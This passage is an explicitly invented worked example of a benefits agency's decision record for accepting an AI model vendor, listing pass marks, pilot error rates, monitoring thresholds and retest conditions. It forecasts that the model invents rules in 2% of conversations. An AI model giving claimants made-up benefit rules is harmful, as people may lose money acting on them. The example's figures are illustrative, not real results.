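The agency can't calculate R with three bidders, but before paying for a test it can still ask which results would change its decision. If none would, it should spend the money on the pilot instead.

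### The agency's decision record

In the earlier tests, C lost six points when its search tool found nothing, but the interval included the agency's limit of five, so it remains unclear whether C meets the limit. The agency therefore asks 1,000 new questions. C loses 55 good answers and gains 30, a fall of 2.5 points. The interval runs from 0.7 to 4.3, which is within the limit.

The officials then write a one-page record of what they decided and why, so that a losing vendor can challenge the decision and their successors can see what would have to change. The results are invented, like the rest of the example.

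| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Accept C for one year, with conditions. Reject A and B, which may resubmit |
| **Claim** | On housing and unemployment benefit, in English and Spanish, C admits gaps in the rules at least 80% of the time and answers settled questions about as well as telephone staff |
| **Not claimed** | That C is honest in general, or that it would be safe with access to case files |
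| **Pass marks** | 80% each for correctness, admitting gaps and steadiness, fixed before the bids were open |
| **Results** | C: 83%, 85%, 84%. B failed on gaps (66%). A failed on gaps (48%) and steadiness (79%) |
| **Main doubt about the mark** | Another panel might have set the mark for gaps as high as 87%, and C would have failed |
| **Pilot** | Six serious errors in 1,000 replies, against nine in 1,000 telephone calls. Allowing for errors that staff missed, about 1,500 a year if C handles 200,000 conversations |
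| **Given no weight** | The vendors' honesty scores and attack success rates, which came from different tests, and Gray Swan's rates, because C will not carry out tasks |
| **Weakest step in the argument** | Staff checked every reply in the pilot. Nobody has seen what claimants do with C's answers when nobody checks them |
| **Conditions** | Disability benefit and all other languages stay with staff. C gets no access to case files. The agency corrects the claim of anyone who loses money by following C's advice |
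| **Forecast** | Staff will find an invented rule in 2% of conversations |
| **Monitoring** | 400 random conversations a month. At 14 invented rules, C stops answering questions about money until the agency finds the cause |
| **Retest** | Before any new model version, and after any change to the search tool, the standing instructions or the benefit rates |
| **Expiry** | Twelve months after launch, unless the agency repeats the tests with new questions and signs again |
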